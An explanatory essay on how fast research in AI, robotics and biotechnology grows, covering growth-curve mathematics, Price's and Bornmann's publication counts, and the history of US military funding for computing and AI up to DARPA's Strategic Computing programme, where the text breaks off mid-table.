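# How fast research in AI, robotics and biotechnology grows, and how military and commercial money drives it

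## What the claim says and how growth in research is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human thought. Robotics builds machines that sense and act in the physical world, and biotechnology uses living cells and their molecules in medicine, farming and industry. Universities, companies and government laboratories research all three fields, and some of the public money for this work comes through defence ministries. Commentators often say that this research grows exponentially and that military and corporate money keeps it growing.

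In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us—Revisited*, the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader (2015) wrote that "the rate of knowledge production has been exponential" and that the funding had come from governments' military budgets, much of it contracted out to industry, and increasingly from global corporations. He gave no figures for either claim, and he attributed the exponential pace to faster computers, not money. Nader was returning to an essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who had described the funding differently. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came largely from military work in government laboratories, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were being developed "almost exclusively" by companies.

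The claim contains three statements, and each can be true or false without the others:

- Research output, meaning what research produces that people can count (chiefly papers and patents), grows exponentially.
- Money from armed forces and companies causes that growth.
- Both statements hold for AI, robotics and biotechnology alike.

The number of papers could grow exponentially simply because more countries train more scientists, whoever pays them, and the usual account of the cause would then be wrong. Military money could also drive a burst of research that levels off within a decade, which would not be exponential growth. A rise in both spending and papers wouldn't show which caused the other, because promising results also attract money. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) compared British publications with British economic output, but assumed the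 direction of cause by treating money as a necessary input to science.

The three fields may not behave alike, because their funding differs. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) reports that private funding for AI research in the United States is at least a hundred times federal funding, and that the imbalance seems smaller in biotechnology.

### Growth curves and doubling times

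A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each period, even if that percentage is small. Savings that earn a constant 1% interest grow exponentially, but sales that triple one year and rise by 50% the next do not, because the rate changes. If the number of publications starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year, it reaches 110 after one year and 121 after two, so the yearly increase rises from 10 to 11 while the rate stays the same.

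Such a quantity doubles at regular intervals. After T years at a yearly growth rate g it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 7% a year, g is 0.07, and the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.0677, or about 10 years. At 4.1%, the overall rate that Bornmann and colleagues estimated for the world's scientific publications since the seventeenth century, it gives 17.3 years. The difference compounds, so over fifty years a quantity grows to about 29 times its original size at 7%, but only about 7 times at 4.1%.

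Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard equation, the quantity y grows at the rate dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y, where L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. Growth slows because the term in brackets is close to 1 while y is small and falls toward zero as y nears L.

Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. In the simplest case it rises in proportion to the quantity, so that dy/dt = ay², where a is a constant, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, so infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 years. No real count can become infinite, so hyperbolic growth cannot continue indefinitely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a milder pattern in his *Singularity is Near Appendix*, "doubly exponential" growth,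 in which the growth rate grows exponentially but the quantity stays finite at every date. His example is computing power per unit of cost, not research output.

A logarithmic chart makes the curves easier to tell apart. Equal multiples take up equal space on its vertical axis, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000.

| Curve | Percentage growth rate | Doubling time | Line on a logarithmic chart |
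|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Constant | Straight; a steeper line means faster growth |
| Logistic | Falls towards zero | Lengthens until no further doubling is possible | Nearly straight at first, then flattens under the ceiling |
| Hyperbolic | Rises with the quantity | Shortens each time | Bends upward ever more steeply |

Real series rarely fit any of these kinds of growth cleanly. An earlier study, Bornmann and Mutz's *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), counted the works that later papers cite, by the year the cited works appeared. One set of estimates puts growth at 0.28% a year until the 1750s, 3.1% until the late 1920s and 9.35% until about 2002. The doubling time drops from 250 years to 22 and then to 8, which on a logarithmic chart could look like hyperbolic growth in steps. But scientists cite recent work more than old work, so the method exaggerates the speed-up.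 In the same estimates, the count shrinks by 26% a year after 2002, because the newest works had little time to collect citations.

### Why the early part of a logistic curve misleads

Suppose research output follows a logistic curve, starting at 1% of an unknown ceiling and initially growing at about 7% a year. When it reaches a tenth of the ceiling, about 35 years later, its growth rate has fallen only to about 6.3%. Output has grown 9.7-fold over those 35 years, compared with 10.7-fold under pure exponential growth. On a logarithmic chart that just fits the data, the gap between the two lines is about one twenty-fifth of the chart's height, which ordinary year-to-year noise easily hides.

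Early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually stop the growth, and more careful measurement does not necessarily help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies S-shaped curves, such as the logistic, and constructs a family in which growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. It plots the curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Early on, all four are the same exponential, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements from that period could not reveal which ceiling applies.

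Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) describes how the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the United States censuses of 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could not exceed 197 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues note that production kept rising, as did the number of papers predicting an imminent peak. These failures are a reason for caution about declaring that growth in research is about to end. They don't support the forecast that it will continue, because a logistic curve would also have produced a straight line through past data.

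Statistical tests on publication counts leave some of the same doubt. Bornmann and colleagues scored how well several curves fit the counts, with lower scores meaning a better fit. For all publications, a single exponential scored 2,019 and a single logistic curve 2,206, and they rejected logistic growth. In the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science and robotics, the logistic curve fit slightly better, at 3,331 against 3,346. In the life sciences, which include biotechnology, the exponential fit better. In every group, a chain of exponential stretches with different growth rates fit far better than either single curve, so publications have grown exponentially for long periods, but the rate has changed between them.

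### Effort, output, capabilities and knowledge

The claim that research is growing can refer to any of four quantities. One is research effort, which means the researchers, equipment and computing that go into research, usually measured in money. Economists adjust this spending for wages, because a pay rise for the same scientists buys no extra research. Governments often report effort as a share of the economy instead, which can hide growth, because spending at a constant share grows as fast as the economy does. In the mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, R&D spending was 2.7% of gross domestic product in 2024, unchanged since 2020 (OECD, 2026). Government R&D budgets in the same countries fell by 4.1% after inflation in 2024, while governments shifted them from energy and the environment towards defence, so the military share can grow even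 when total public funding shrinks.

Research output is easier to count, but the growth rate depends on what is counted. Bornmann and colleagues counted all papers published to date, and their 4.1% is the growth rate of that total. Such a total cannot fall, and it rises even if a field's output stays at 100 papers a year. Papers also differ enormously in value, and researchers may split one finding across several papers.

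Capabilities are what a technology can do, such as how many calculations a computer performs per second for a given price. Joy extrapolated from Moore's law, the long and regular improvement of computer chips, and expected machines in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, or one doubling every 18 months for thirty years. Most technologies have not improved so regularly. Stanford University's review describes long periods of gradual improvement broken by sudden bursts, for instance in timekeeping and crop yields, and concludes that the steady fall in the cost of computation is coming to an end.

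The claim seems to be about growth in knowledge, which has no agreed unit. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told a hearing that information technologies generally double in capability and price-performance every year, and he included "the size and scope of human knowledge in general" among the things that double. Anything that doubles yearly grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while the stock of scientific publications, growing at 4.1% a year, increases by about half. Faster computers are not enough by themselves to show that people understand a thousand times as much.

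Capability can lag knowledge by decades, as it did with magnetic resonance imaging. University researchers discovered the underlying effect in the 1940s, but the first medical scanners took about three more decades of research. A measure of what hospitals could do would have shown no gain from that research for thirty years, then a sudden leap.

### What the funding terms mean

Research and development (R&D) runs from basic science to the design and testing of products. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which statisticians use to collect R&D figures, defines it as "creative and systematic work" that aims to add to what people know and to find new uses for existing knowledge. The work must aim at something new and have an uncertain outcome, so inventing a better way to measure temperature counts as R&D but keeping daily temperature records does not.

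Defence R&D here means R&D that a defence ministry pays for, whoever carries it out. Some statistics classify it by purpose instead. The Australian Government's research classification, for example, covers work done for military reasons, including nuclear and space research, even if it has civil uses. Research on American nuclear warheads has a military purpose but is funded through the Department of Energy, so it counts as defence R&D only when classified by purpose. Joy once worked for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, putting the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system on the internet. That work was defence R&D under the definition used here because the Pentagon paid for it, though most of its eventual users were civilians.

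Capital expenditure is money a company spends on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Not all of it serves research, because a company may use the same chips to train an experimental model one week and to serve paying customers the next. A comparison of corporate and government research money therefore depends on whether the corporate figure includes capital expenditure.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is economic output per combined unit of labour and capital. If output rises by 5% while labour and capital together rise by 3%, TFP has grown by about 2%. Economists commonly use it to measure technical progress, although better management can raise it too.

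Public research money crowds in private money when it leads companies to spend more of their own funds on research than they otherwise would, and crowds it out when it leads them to spend less. Either effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a company would have spent without the public money.

A budget request is what a government department asks for, and an appropriation is what the legislature grants. For fiscal 2026 the US Department of Defense requested $142.0 billion for research, development, test and evaluation, and Congress appropriated $145.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The appropriation became law four months into the fiscal year, and for much of that time a stopgap act barred the department from spending the year's money on new research programmes. The department's total 2026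 request also included $113.3 billion that Congress had already enacted as 2025 money, so anyone adding up the two years could count the same dollars twice.

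## 1665 to 1963: science is found to grow exponentially

Most statements that science grows exponentially go back to Derek de Solla Price (1922–1983), a British physicist who became a historian of science. In 1947 he took a job teaching applied mathematics in Singapore, where he kept the university's complete run of the *Philosophical Transactions* for safekeeping. The Royal Society of London has published this journal since 1665. Yagi, Badash and Beaver (1996), in *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*, describe how Price, their former teacher, stacked the volumes in date order as he read them and noticed that the height of the piles grew exponentially. Almost nobody took an interest when he announced the finding.

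### What Price counted

A single journal may grow only because its editors decide to print more. Price's first paper on the subject, *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), therefore used two collections whose compilers had tried to cover a whole field. One, for physics in general, was *Physics Abstracts*, a periodical that summarises new papers. Between 1920 and 1937, the total number of abstracts it had published since 1900 closely followed an exponential curve, doubling every ten or eleven years.

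His other collection covered determinants and matrices, a specialised branch of algebra. The total number of papers grew from one in 1760 and doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880. After that, mathematicians added a roughly constant number of papers each year, so growth became linear and the percentage rate fell. Price thought it unlikely that the bibliography becoming less complete could explain a change that lasted so long.

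He also found that the literature on determinants lost about three years of normal growth from 1940 to 1945, and he concluded that wars prevented more scientific papers than they led to by stimulating research. He gave every paper equal weight, which works only if the mix of important and trivial papers stays the same, and he seriously doubted that it had in earlier periods.

Over the next decade Price extended the counts to scientists, journals and funding. He published many of the results in *Science since Babylon* (1961) and returned to them in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), which gave the doubling time as 10 to 15 years. *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, which he gave in the same decade, put the growth in the number of journals, including those that had closed, at 5% a year since the seventeenth century, or about a factor of ten every fifty years. Two of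 every three had closed, leaving about 35,000.

His best-known remark, that 90% of all the scientists who ever lived were alive at the time, follows from the doubling time. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every T years, and each lives for L years after starting work, the share still alive is 1 − 2^(−L/T). With L at 45 years and T at 15, it is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. With T at 10, it is about 96%. The share depends only on L and T, so the remark would have been just as true in 1800 if growth had been steady.

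Other people's counts gave mixed support for exponential growth. Before she became his student, Eri Yagi applied the method to Japanese doctorates in science from 1898 to 1957 and to the membership of a Japanese society for physics and mathematics. Yagi and colleagues report that nearly all the curves showed exponential growth, with a doubling every 10 to 15 years. Lawrence Badash, another student, spent the summer of 1961 counting entries, journals, subscribers and staff for *Chemical Abstracts*, and most of his plots showed no pattern.

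### Why old science should produce new science

If the scientific literature doubles every 11 years, scientists publishing at the current rate would need about 16 years (11 / ln 2) to produce as much as already exists. Price needed to explain why that rate should keep rising in proportion to the total.

In 1951 he compared research to exploring a continent. In unknown territory each discovery stimulates others, so growth is exponential. Once a region is familiar, researchers develop it at a steady rate and growth becomes linear, as might have happened with determinants after 1880. He also argued that if each scientist publishes about the same amount, exponential growth means that a subject attracts newcomers in proportion to the activity already there.

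By 1965 Price could use the *Science Citation Index*, a new database recording which papers cite which. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he estimated that the average paper receives one citation a year indefinitely and that each new paper contains about 12 citations. A stock of 1,200 papers then attracts 1,200 citations a year, enough for 100 new papers, so the literature grows by about 8% a year and doubles in about nine years. A paper is half as useful after ten years, but by then there are twice as many new papers to cite it, so its citation rate stays the same.

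The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show what causes the growth. Every citation to one paper is a reference in another. If each new paper has 12 references and the total number of papers grows by a twelfth every year, old papers must average one citation a year, whatever drives the growth. If a government had doubled the number of new papers in one year by funding more research, old papers would have averaged two citations that year.

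In the Chicago lecture, Price mentioned trial studies of American papers from the years when federal funds began to replace private and university money. He said the change had not altered the growth rate of publication in the fields concerned, but he gave no figures. Even if he was right, growth might have slowed without the federal funds, so this does not show that they made no difference.

Price's counts also leave out much of the research that armed forces and companies pay for. He defined science as what appears in the scientific literature, which excludes secret military work and most technology, where the result is a product or a process. He expected that comparing spending with papers would reveal sectors where a lot of money produced few papers because the aim was military power, prestige or industrial profit. Military or corporate research can therefore grow a great deal without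 the growth appearing in a count of papers.

### Why Price thought the growth must end

Science was growing much faster than the population. The New York Review of Books, reviewing *Little Science, Big Science*, put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the American labour force, and research spending at about the same share of national output. If the labour force stayed the same size, scientists would make up all of it after 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every 10 to 15 years, that would happen between 2019 and 2048.

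Price made the same point when he wrote that science had already grown by five orders of magnitude and that another two would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* quotes the passage. He inferred that the exponential curve was the early part of a logistic one. He was less sure about the timing, and wrote only that it was "just possible" that the slowdown had begun.

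In 1965 he argued more definitely that, since about 1950, the numbers of papers and scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further below the old trend. Recovery from the Second World War had hidden this at first. He expected the change from free growth to saturation to take about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, which puts the end of the old pattern between 1980 and 1995.

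The interval does not depend on where the ceiling is. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the size already reached to the growth remaining has a constant doubling time, equal to that of the early exponential growth. Three doublings multiply that ratio by eight, which takes science from about 26% of the ceiling to about 74%. Price still had to judge from the data that the change had started in 1950, and early logistic data are poor evidence for that kind of judgement.

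Price expected scientific growth to slow in the leading countries, but he thought developing countries would grow fast enough for world science to keep its usual doubling time. Later critics often overlook this part of his forecast.

### What counts over three and a half centuries show

Bornmann and colleagues tested the idea on far more data than Price had. They combined data up to 2018 from four databases: Dimensions (from 1665), Microsoft Academic (from 1800), Scopus (from 1861) and Web of Science (from 1900). Overall growth averaged 4.10% a year, but the rate differed considerably between periods. Their statistical model estimated when the growth rate changed as well as the rate in each period.

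| Publications | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | To 1809 | 2.9% | 24.5 years |
| All | 1809–1881 | 5.6% | 12.6 years |
| All | 1881–1952 | 3.8% | 18.7 years |
| All | Since 1952 | 5.1% | 14.0 years |
| Life sciences | To 1808 | 4.2% | 17.0 years |
| Life sciences | 1808–1848 | 8.2% | 8.8 years |
| Life sciences | 1848–1940 | 4.7% | 15.2 years |
| Life sciences | Since 1940 | 4.8% | 14.8 years |
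| Physical and technical sciences | To 1793 | 3.2% | 21.8 years |
| Physical and technical sciences | 1793–1809 | Over 20% | 3.1 years |
| Physical and technical sciences | 1809–1936 | 4.8% | 14.8 years |
| Physical and technical sciences | 1936–1943 | −2.8% | None |
| Physical and technical sciences | Since 1943 | 5.5% | 12.9 years |

Bornmann and colleagues connect the fast growth after 1809 with the Industrial Revolution, and the slower growth after 1881 with two economic depressions and two world wars. The slowdown began more than thirty years before the First World War, so war can explain only part of it. Bornmann and colleagues did not test these explanations and had none for the burst of growth in the physical sciences between 1793 and 1809.

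The decline from 1936 to 1943 cannot be real, because the figures are running totals. Bornmann and colleagues' margin of error is wide enough to include slow growth. Open publication did suffer during the war, partly because governments kept research secret. The growth rate for the physical sciences since 1943 is also slightly uncertain, because the reported slope implies 6.0% a year, not 5.5%.

Over the whole period, publications in the life sciences grew by 5.07% a year and those in the physical and technical sciences by 5.51%, both faster than publications as a whole. This may be partly because the two fields started from almost nothing. The fitted totals at the beginning are about three publications in the life sciences and one in the physical sciences, compared with more than ninety for all subjects. The growth rates since the Second World War are a better basis for comparing the two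 fields, and in that period the physical and technical sciences have grown somewhat faster than the life sciences.

### Why the modern figure is slower than Price's

The overall doubling time of 17.3 years is longer than Price's 10 to 15 years mainly because it includes the slow periods. The doubling times for 1809 to 1881 and for the years since 1952 fall within his range. His physics series covered 17 years of peace, and most of the exponential part of his mathematics series fell in the nineteenth century, when growth was fast. His long-run figure for journals, a factor of ten every fifty years, equals 4.7% a year, or a doubling time of 15 years, which is not far from the modern estimate.

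Running totals also grow too fast at first if the count starts at an arbitrary date. If yearly output were constant and the count began in 1900, the total would double in the second year and rise by half in the third. Bornmann and colleagues dropped the first five years of every series because those years looked like an artefact. Price's physics total began in 1900 and his exponential stretch began twenty years later, so the same effect may have slightly shortened his doubling time.

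Studies limited to the twentieth century find faster growth. Kwiek (2023) cites Dong and colleagues, who found that publications doubled every 12 years over the past century. Milojević, in a chapter for the OECD, reports that publications in the Web of Science were doubling every nine years just after the Second World War. Yearly output can double quickly as it recovers from a wartime low, while the running total, which includes everything published before the war, grows much more slowly.

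### How database coverage distorts growth rates

A database lists only some of the papers that exist, and that share changes over time. Its count is the true number of papers multiplied by the share it covers, so when coverage increases, the count grows faster than science does. If true output rises by 3% a year while coverage increases from 50% to 75% over twenty years, the count rises by about 5.1% a year. A reader who sees only the count cannot tell that about two of those percentage points come from better indexing.

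Coverage can also bias the result downwards if a database leaves out journals or languages in which new research appears. A presentation published by the US National Academies repeats an estimate by Wagner and Wong (2011) that the Web of Science holds only 3% of all scientific output. The presentation treats the figure cautiously and adds that even 80% would be a lot of unseen publications. With so much research outside the database, a modest change in its selection rules could noticeably change the measured growth rate.

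Using four databases reduces the problem for recent decades but not for early ones. Before 1800 only Dimensions has data, and Bornmann and colleagues filled in the other three with statistical estimates. The growth rate for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries therefore depends on one database's collection of old publications. Bornmann and colleagues also found that databases with more publications at the start showed slower growth in that first period, as one would expect if thin coverage of old work exaggerates later growth.

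Microsoft Academic's software collected records from publishers' websites, so it may have missed old work that nobody had put online. Of its 212 million records, 77 million had no document type. Bornmann and colleagues left these out of the main analysis, then repeated it with them included and found little difference.

### Whether science has reached its ceiling

The American physicist Goodstein (1994) argued in *The Big Crunch* that Price had been right that exponential growth would end. He extended Price's line for scientific journals and got a million journals by 2000, whereas about 40,000 existed when he wrote. But Price's figures counted every journal ever founded. If two in three had closed, as in Price's day, about 330,000 of the million would still be publishing. That is still eight times the actual number, so the growth in journals probably did slow sharply, though much less than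 Goodstein's comparison suggests.

The number of papers kept growing. In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) call Price's prediction "strikingly false". They analysed 3.3 million papers from 1900 to 2020 and estimate that mainstream journals now publish more than 3.5 million papers a year in science, technology and medicine, not counting journals that print almost anything for a fee. They attribute this growth to the worldwide spread of universities and education. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an excerpt in Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, also find that publication has kept growing exponentially. They think there are many possible causes and point to international networks of researchers who work together.

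These findings contradict the idea that world science was about to level off, but not Price's 1965 forecast, which predicted saturation only in the leading countries. British figures, however, contradict that narrower forecast. The cumulative number of British publications grew by 6.8% a year until 1959 and then by 8.65% a year until 1983, just when Price expected growth to falter. Growth then fell to 6.4% a year, still faster than in the world as a whole.

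Bornmann and colleagues compared the growth of publications with that of British economic output. Publications grew by 4.97% a year and the economy by 3.05%. The economic figures include inflation, which helps explain why the economy appears to have grown by over 14% a year in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison is therefore poor evidence on whether a richer economy produces more research.

Individual subjects grow less regularly than science as a whole. In *Revisiting De Solla Price*, Teli and Dutta (2020) collected 198 articles, published from 1913 to 2018, on how the literature of particular subjects had grown. The articles reported 214 growth patterns, of which Teli and Dutta classed 109 as exponential or logistic, 67 as having no definite pattern, 19 as linear, 14 as other curves and 5 as declining. They regard the first group as support for Price, but it combines exponential curves,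 which do not level off, with logistic curves, which do. They found exponential growth more than twice as common as logistic growth, at 35% against 15%. Some fields followed neither curve, so AI and biotechnology need not grow as science in general does.

Some evidence suggests that science is still growing, but more slowly than before. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz found that publications in the Web of Science grew by only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the difference from their newer figure of 4.10% to the longer period it covers. However, the older figure is the growth rate of yearly output, while the newer one is the growth rate of the running total. If yearly output keeps growing by 3% a year while the total is growing by 5%, the total's growth rate will gradually fall towards 3%. The Web of Science is the most selective of the four databases,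 so the slowdown may partly reflect which publications it includes.

Price's argument about the supply of scientists has held up better than his dates. Kwiek cites figures showing that the number of scholars doubled every 11 years, slightly faster than the number of publications. Bornmann and colleagues discuss a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Fanelli and Larivière (2016), which found that researchers publish no more papers than they did a century ago, after accounting for co-authorship. More papers have therefore required more scientists, and a limit on the number of scientists would eventually limit the number of papers unless each scientist began to produce more.

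## 1940 to 2007: military money founds computing, AI and robotics research

The armed forces at first provided most of the money for training scientists in American computing. Two histories trace this funding in detail. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) covers federal support for computing since 1945, but it concentrates on programmes that proved influential, so it makes success look more common than it was. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) covers a billion-dollar AI programme of the 1980s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran the programme, commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the historians had finished.

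### Wartime computing and air defence

During the Second World War, the US Army wanted to calculate the paths of shells faster than people could by hand. Its ballistics laboratory paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer in the United States. ENIAC started work a few weeks after the war ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. By 1950 the federal government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computing, much less than it spent on aircraft and missiles.

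Whirlwind, one of the most important early computers, nearly lost most of its funding. It began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator, and the engineer Jay Forrester turned it into a general-purpose computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 he expected it to cost almost $3 million. The Office of Naval Research planned to cut the yearly budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951. The Air Force then took over much of the cost, because it wanted a computer that could track Soviet bombers. Late that year MIT demonstrated a prototype of magnetic-core memory, which became the dominant form of computer memory and remained so until 1973. The Navy and Air Force spent $17.4 million on Whirlwind, and MIT earned $25 million in royalties from the memory.

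The Air Force used the design in SAGE, a network of 23 centres that collected radar data and directed fighter aircraft. SAGE cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date when the last centre opened in 1963, because missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. The computer industry gained more from SAGE. IBM built 56 computers for the system and earned over $500 million. The organisation that wrote the software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses.

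Purchases helped the industry differently from research grants. A manufacturer with a guaranteed order can afford to design a new machine, and it learns to make the machine more cheaply as it builds more. According to the National Research Council, IBM built its 701 computer in the early 1950s partly because two nuclear weapons laboratories had promised to buy at least one each. In 1955 one of them, at Livermore in California, ordered a supercomputer and required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. In the early 1960s the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft used most of the first integrated circuits, or chips, which were still too expensive for most commercial products. Prices fell as production grew, and companies began to buy chips too.

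Roland and Shiman report that the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s. Its share fell to half by 1965, a quarter by the mid-1970s and 15% by 1979, partly because a commercial industry with its own laboratories had grown up. The government still supplied the vast majority of universities' money for computing research.

### Long grants to a few laboratories

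AI began with private money as well as military money. In 1956 researchers met for a summer at Dartmouth College to plan the new field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500, and companies paid for their own staff to attend. One of the four organisers worked at IBM and another at Bell Laboratories. Meanwhile the Air Force was funding the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell developed it with a colleague at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank. IBM soon lost interest in AI, and in about 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for it.

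The Pentagon created ARPA, later renamed DARPA, in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The office's budget grew from $9 million that year to $23 million in 1970, or about 12% a year. Its largest university project, Project MAC at MIT, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The project worked mainly on letting many people use one computer at once, but about a third of its annual budget went to AI.

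A programme manager at DARPA who wanted to fund a laboratory had to convince only the head of the office and the agency's director. No panel of outside scientists reviewed the proposal. DARPA preferred teams to individuals, and its contracts often ran for several years, so a laboratory could buy a computer and promise graduate students support until they finished their doctorates. DARPA asked for little in return. Newell, who ran such a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), told an interviewer, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

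Most of the AI money went to four places: MIT, Carnegie, Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Student numbers at the university centres grew quickly in the first decade. Most graduates could not expect a career at the laboratory that had trained them, so they took its methods elsewhere. Roland and Shiman also see disadvantages in this system. The agency recruited its managers from the researchers it funded, and a few laboratories with similar ideas could keep money from other approaches.

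SRI used its grant to build a mobile robot, Shakey. The centre opened in 1966 to make machines that could gather and send information in a hostile environment, an obvious military use. Shakey had a camera and moved around a few specially prepared rooms, pushing blocks from place to place. This required it to interpret images, understand simple commands and plan its actions. The planning program, STRIPS, described each action by the conditions it required and the changes it made, then searched for a series of actions that led to the goal. According to the National Research Council, STRIPS and SRI's work on machine vision had lasting value, but the programme drew heavy criticism when DARPA began to expect more practical results.

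### Machine translation loses its funding

The first big withdrawal of funding was from machine translation. By 1964 the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had supported this research for about a decade, mostly to read Russian documents. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and that the academy formed a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

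The committee found no shortage of human translators. Readers took about twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation, and the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Editing the output did not help much, since the Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver an edited document, whereas outside translators took at least 65. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but in its *Recommendations*, published by the National Academies Press, it called for funding for computational linguistics as a science.

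The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* says that funding for machine translation ended abruptly and that the National Science Foundation then ignored the field until 1985. The details in Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) suggest a slower decline. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University had received no money since 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The ALPAC committee therefore sped up a decline that disappointing results had already started.

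Hutchins also thinks the committee was unfair to the researchers. The committee put the cost of the work at $20 million, but that included computer equipment and other items. American research on machine translation may have cost $12 million to $13 million. The committee also compared general systems, some experimental, with a 1954 demonstration that could handle only a restricted set of sentences. But Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and the return on the money was low.

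### The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

In November 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The rule, known as the Mansfield Amendment after the senator who proposed it, came out of opposition to the Vietnam War and to military influence on universities, and had little to do with AI's progress. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept following it.

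DARPA's AI grants to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell at first, but the laboratories had to write more reports and promise more tangible results. Other computing research lost more funding. Some military programmes moved to the National Science Foundation, which increased its own spending on basic computing research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973. According to the National Research Council, this did not fully make up for the military cuts, and in 1975 defence funding for mathematics and computer science reached its lowest level in two decades.

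Histories differ on how far DARPA shifted from basic to applied computing research. Roland and Shiman put basic research at 60% of the computing office's budget in the early 1970s and 42% in 1980. The National Research Council says applied work already made up more than half in the early 1970s, which would make the shift smaller.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had no expertise in AI, to review the field. In 1973 he reported that any successes it had came from older disciplines, and he was especially critical of robotics. The council then cut its support for AI, and the University of Edinburgh's project on Freddy, a robot that could assemble simple objects, ended. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, with the Alvey programme for advanced computing.

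The Lighthill report's influence in the United States is less certain. The Defense Department's own panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. But the computer scientist Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country". George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, had been demanding practical results anyway. Before approving a project, he wanted to know how its researchers would measure success and what they would have achieved by the halfway point.

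Speech recognition did badly under this regime. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a system that could understand 1,000 words of continuous speech. Carnegie's entry, Harpy, came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully settled the test conditions in advance. Some DARPA managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase. IBM continued its own research. Two of Carnegie's students, James and Janet Baker, worked at IBM before founding Dragon Systems, which released a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997, 26 years after the DARPA programme began.

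### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

By the early 1980s the Reagan administration was increasing military spending, and Japan had announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, wanted more money for basic research and thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Kahn was reluctant to promise specific uses. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to, and won approval for the programme in Washington by offering the Army a driverless vehicle, Air Force pilots a talking assistant, and the Navy software to help manage battles.

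DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years, by Roland and Shiman's estimate. Unlike the grants of the 1960s, about half of the money or more went to industry, mostly to established defence contractors. The National Research Council gives the federal totals for AI research in the first five years:

| Year | Basic research ($ million) | Applied research ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Strategic Computing's part of the total ($ million) |
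|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 49 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 63 |
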